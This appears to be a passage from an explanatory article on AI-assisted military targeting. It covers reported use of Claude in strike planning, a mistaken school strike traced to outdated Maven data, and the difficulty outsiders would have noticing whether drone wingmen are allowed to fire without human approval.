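AI has affected attack decisions more visibly on the ground, where software has helped people choose targets much faster but they have kept the final say. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working at once, so that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target.

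In the early days of the war, the United States mistakenly struck an Iranian school near a military base. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the attack killed 175 people, most of them young girls, and that some people speculated that Claude was involved. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed the Maven Smart System, the military's software for assessing targets, and the officials behind it. The school had stopped being part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but the information in Maven was out of date. Baker wrote that people had failed to update a database and that others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

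As far as is publicly known, none of this involved an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. It was much more like an F-22 pilot seeing a symbol marked "probably hostile" and pressing a button. There was time to check the school against a recent photograph because a school doesn't move, but a contact closing at 600 m/s allows much less checking. If drone wingmen develop in the same way, the Air Force could keep its promise for decades while the pilot's decision mattered less and less.

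### How an outsider would notice

Kendall argues that foreign inspectors couldn't tell whether a weapon is set to fire without human approval. Americans outside the Pentagon would also have trouble telling. DefenseScoop describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons go through its reviews, so the public might not hear about it if the Air Force began reviewing a drone wingman that selects its own targets.

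Test reports would probably show earlier than official statements that the Air Force was preparing to let drone wingmen fire on their own. It would first need to test them with the link cut and friendly aircraft among the contacts. The July and November shots, as publicly described, had one target each, and a human operator chose it in at least the July test. DARPA's drones attacked virtual targets with their links cut in 2018, but such a test would be new for a CCA, and the Air Force might well keep it secret.

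The people who would judge such tests have less support than Kendall's condition about confidence requires. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, but Liang notes that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In October GAO reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). GAO's survey included software for recognising targets, which a drone wingman would have to do correctly if no pilot were checking it.
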